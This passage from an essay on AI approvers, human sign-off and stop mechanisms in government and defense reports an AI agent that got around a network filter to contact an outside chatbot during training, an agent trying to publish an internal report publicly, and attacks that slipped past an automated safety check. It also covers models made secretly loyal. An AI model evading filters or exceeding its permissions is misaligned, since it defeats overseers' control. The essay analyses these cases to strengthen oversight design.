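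Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Under the break-even rule for a second approver, a check that catches less than a third as many errors justifies less than a third of the wait. The fiftieth approval of a shift may therefore not be worth waiting for, even if the first one was.

People examined larger decisions more critically. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented. They may often have rejected a sound plan because they preferred another, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught, but it suggests that they read the plans. At some point, 62 percent of users had either turned off the smaller requests or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Norwegian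 hospital staff treated the override for patient records in much the same way.

These results may not fully apply to government. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code they were protecting. A general who receives one request a year to deploy troops at home will surely read it. The results are more relevant to an official who approves dozens of payments, account closures or network blocks in a shift, and AI agents are likely to create more of that work.

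### AI systems as approvers

An AI approver answers in seconds and doesn't tire. In the same study, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. The totals that the company published give the full comparison:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **AI blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **AI approved** | 6 | 110 |

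The bottom row shows what a human would have added as a second approver after the AI. The AI missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, which raises the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 if human and machine errors had been independent, so the commands the AI missed were apparently hard for people as well.

Human approval of every request therefore added very little in this setting, but the result depends on the kind of mistake. An AI check is good at catching commands that would delete a database or give someone more access than the task needs, because the danger is visible in the request. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but the check stopped it. A request to disconnect a hospital server, however, may not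 show that nurses on six wards are using it to check doses, and an approver who doesn't know that, human or AI, can't catch the mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An AI approver is also open to attack in ways a person is not. An enemy with a copy of the model, or just access to it, can try thousands of requests in private until one passes. Anthropic's check missed 12 percent of the synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, so the check should do much better on ordinary requests, but a government has to expect attacks like these.

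Requiring three or five AI approvers is easy, but it adds less protection when they are copies of one model. Copies have the same training and the same gaps, so a request that deceives one will usually deceive the others. If each approver misses 11 percent of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, two approvers will both miss only 1.2 percent, and three will all miss about 0.1 percent. If half of each approver's misses come from a shared weakness, two together miss almost 6 percent, about five times the independent figure. In the extreme case, five identical copies still miss 11 percent. Asking a model the same question twice can catch a random slip, but not an error it learned in training.

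Using models from different companies to request and approve actions provides only limited protection, because the models can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, far more often than by chance. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The problem is worse if the agent and the approver are the same model, because whatever led the agent to propose a bad action may also lead the approver to accept it.

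Someone could also build in the weakness on purpose. Forethought warns that a few people at an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to them, and every copy would share that loyalty. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers. The AI approvers in a quorum should at least come from several independent suppliers too, and they should have different sources of information, as the satellite and radar crews did during the false missile warnings of 1979.

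AI approvers may be most useful for deciding which requests officials read. If AI screens the 600 daily requests and sends on the 60 that are most serious or doubtful, each official has eight minutes per request. The other 540 actions then go ahead without a human signature. Calling this joint human authorization would be misleading, because it is a standing delegation to a machine. Officials would have to set the limits of that delegation and examine samples of what the AI let through.

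### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Missile defense is the hardest case for joint authorization, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about it. The company's contract barred using its models in autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wanted terms that allowed every lawful use.

Albergotti dates the exchange to early December 2025. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Administration sources say Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. Anthropic denies this and says its proposed contracts allowed missile defense.

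Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Amodei answered his 90-second scenario, in which no human could stop the missiles, with a tentative yes and then said "just call me every time something happens". Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a defense official's version, in which the meeting took place in January 2026 and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile. There may have been more than one conversation, or someone's memory may be wrong. Neither side has published a record, so outsiders can't establish what Amodei said.

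Requiring approval for each shot would often be too slow, whoever the approver is. If the defense needs 60 of the 90 seconds to aim and fire, 30 remain for approval. Under the exponential response times used earlier, an officer who is already at a console and takes 30 seconds on average to respond has a 63 percent chance of approving in time. If two such officers must both approve, the chance is 40 percent. A company executive with an average response time of 30 minutes would have less than a 2 percent chance.

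There is still a case for approving a class of shots in advance, and Michael's own account contains an example. He had also asked about a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, and Anthropic agreed to an exception for a laser that AI would aim. Because the company consented months before any attack, its consent would have caused no delay during one. He says Anthropic was also open to automation for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield whose weapons in orbit would have to act within 90 seconds. The two sides seem to have been closer on missile defense than their quarrel suggests.

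Their deeper disagreement was about cases nobody had listed. Michael objected that he could not foresee every exception for a department of three million people. That is a fair objection to a list of scenarios, but one permission can cover a whole class of them. A single permission to defend people against incoming weapons would have covered the drones, the hypersonic missiles and the ballistic missile. It would not have covered attacks on people, which the two sides actually disagreed about.

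Joint authorization by officials can work the same way. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, three senior officials had to approve most new types before development, including the holder of Michael's post, and three had to approve them again before use. The directive exempted certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Several people can therefore take weeks to decide together what a weapon may do, and then nobody has to be consulted when missiles arrive.

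When officials approve a class of cases in advance, the risk of error moves to how that class is defined. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had to approve the shot, but they had little information besides the computer's label. Better identification of friendly aircraft would have protected the Tornado more than having a second soldier check the same label.

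### A supplier's consent and an official's

A supplier's approval differs from an official's even when both cause the same wait. An official can see secret intelligence, has a legal duty to the public and can lose their job for a bad decision. A company knows little about the operation and has customers and investors to consider. But a president can't dismiss a company's chief executive for refusing, so requiring the company's approval offers some protection if the officials have all become obedient.

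A supplier's influence mostly ends before the action begins. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's statement in a court filing that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it can't see how they are used or shut them down. The company would then have to give or withhold consent through the contract and through what it has trained the model to refuse. Ma reports that Michael told a podcast he worried, after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, that "some refusal" by the software could endanger troops in the next fight. A trained refusal takes no time, but nobody can negotiate over it during an attack, so the Pentagon would need to discover it in testing.

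Michael's solution was to buy models from several companies on the same terms. If any one model is enough, no supplier can delay an operation by refusing a request or because its model fails. But this also removes suppliers as a check, since the Pentagon can use whichever model accepts its request. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on two separate legal bases, which restricts military use of its models, so the company sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026 and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Neither ruling settles who should approve an unforeseen use of AI in an emergency.

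### Stopping an AI system quickly

If people can't approve each action in time, they may still be able to stop the system. Programmers seem to make this shift on their own as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

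A stop has to be fast to be useful, and OpenAI found in September 2026 that its own was not. During training, one of its agents got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful message and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, so staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. Stan mentions no missing approval. The delay was in carrying out the stop, which software should make faster.

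In November the company described a system that it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the output also stops if the control system fails. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the system had worked that way in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. If that person had needed two colleagues to agree, and both were asked at the same time and took 30 minutes each on average, the agent's expected time online would have been about an hour.

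It makes sense to let one person stop a training run, because a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. But a missile defense that shuts down whenever its control system fails leaves the city under it exposed, and an enemy would try to cause that failure. Such a system might require two people to agree to a full shutdown but let one person order it to hold fire against a particular target.

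American politicians disagree about who should have the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down such a system, while a Senate bill from John Kennedy would leave that power with the companies. Stan reports that experts also doubt a single off switch would be enough, because large models run in data centers around the world and a company may not control all of them.

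A stop also cannot undo what the system has already done. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. Cyber Command's AI detects it in 30 milliseconds and attacks the other country's military networks under authority officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has disabled foreign air defenses and damaged power grids. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and the President hears about it at breakfast. A 35-second stop could have limited this attack only if somebody had been watching from the start. The fault in this scenario is that the standing delegation covers far too much. Blocking the intruder's connection is easy to reverse and safe to delegate to a machine. It would also have given the President time to decide whether to attack the other country's air defenses, which could start a war.

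### Slowness as protection

Preparation time may be useful, although the analysis so far treats it as waste. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, describes how civil servants can delay directives, misread them or quietly resist. He suggests that this friction may be part of what protects a country from tyranny. In the 12-hour example, AI would remove most of the 11 hours of preparation, along with the dozens of people who could have used that time to notice what was happening, ask a lawyer, call a reporter or do the work badly.

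South Korea came close to testing this on the night of December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which could end it by majority vote. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, withheld it three times because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. That delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they landed shortly before midnight. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members, some of whom had climbed over walls to get in, voted unanimously to end martial law. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he had received an order to bring lawmakers out of the building and had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way there.

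Nobody can say whether the vote would have failed without those 40 minutes, but the delay clearly did good. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the reluctance with which soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented something much worse.

AI would affect the two colonels' actions differently because they relied on different kinds of power. Kim had a formal power to withhold clearance and asked a sensible question before using it. A government could keep that check in a highly automated military by requiring a human's clearance, and it would still work if everything around it took seconds. No rule gave Cho the power to stop troops from crossing a bridge. He could do it because he commanded the soldiers and the order could reach them only through him.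 If the troops had been machines that took orders directly from the top, there would have been no commander in between to hold them back.

Slowness is a crude protection against abuse, though, because it also delays lawful orders. Officers' fear of using soldiers near a legislature helped South Korea in 2024, but similar fears delayed the National Guard at the US Capitol in 2021. An official can also stall a lawful order because she dislikes the elected government that gave it. Famous cases of good refusals and official inquiries into bad delays are both unrepresentative, and nobody has counted how often stalling stops an abuse or obstructs ordinary government.

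Training AI to refuse some orders might replace some of what is lost. Forethought favors a proposal to have government AI follow the law rather than just its instructions. This could fail, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, where a country rushing to match a rival deploys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Copies of one model would also all refuse or all obey, whereas Yoon needed the cooperation of several commanders who each decided for himself. The response of an army that runs on one model would depend on training that few people have seen. Good training would make this safer than relying on the conscience of whichever colonel is on duty, but if the training is bad, there is no other commander who might hesitate.

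A government that automates preparation can choose to add some delay back. There are few lawful reasons to send soldiers into a legislature or detain thousands of people within minutes, so the law could require several named people to approve such orders and a wait of some hours before they take effect. Flood rescue and missile defense would have no such wait. A leader who wants to avoid the rule will claim there is an emergency, as Yoon did, so the approvers will need the time and standing to disagree.
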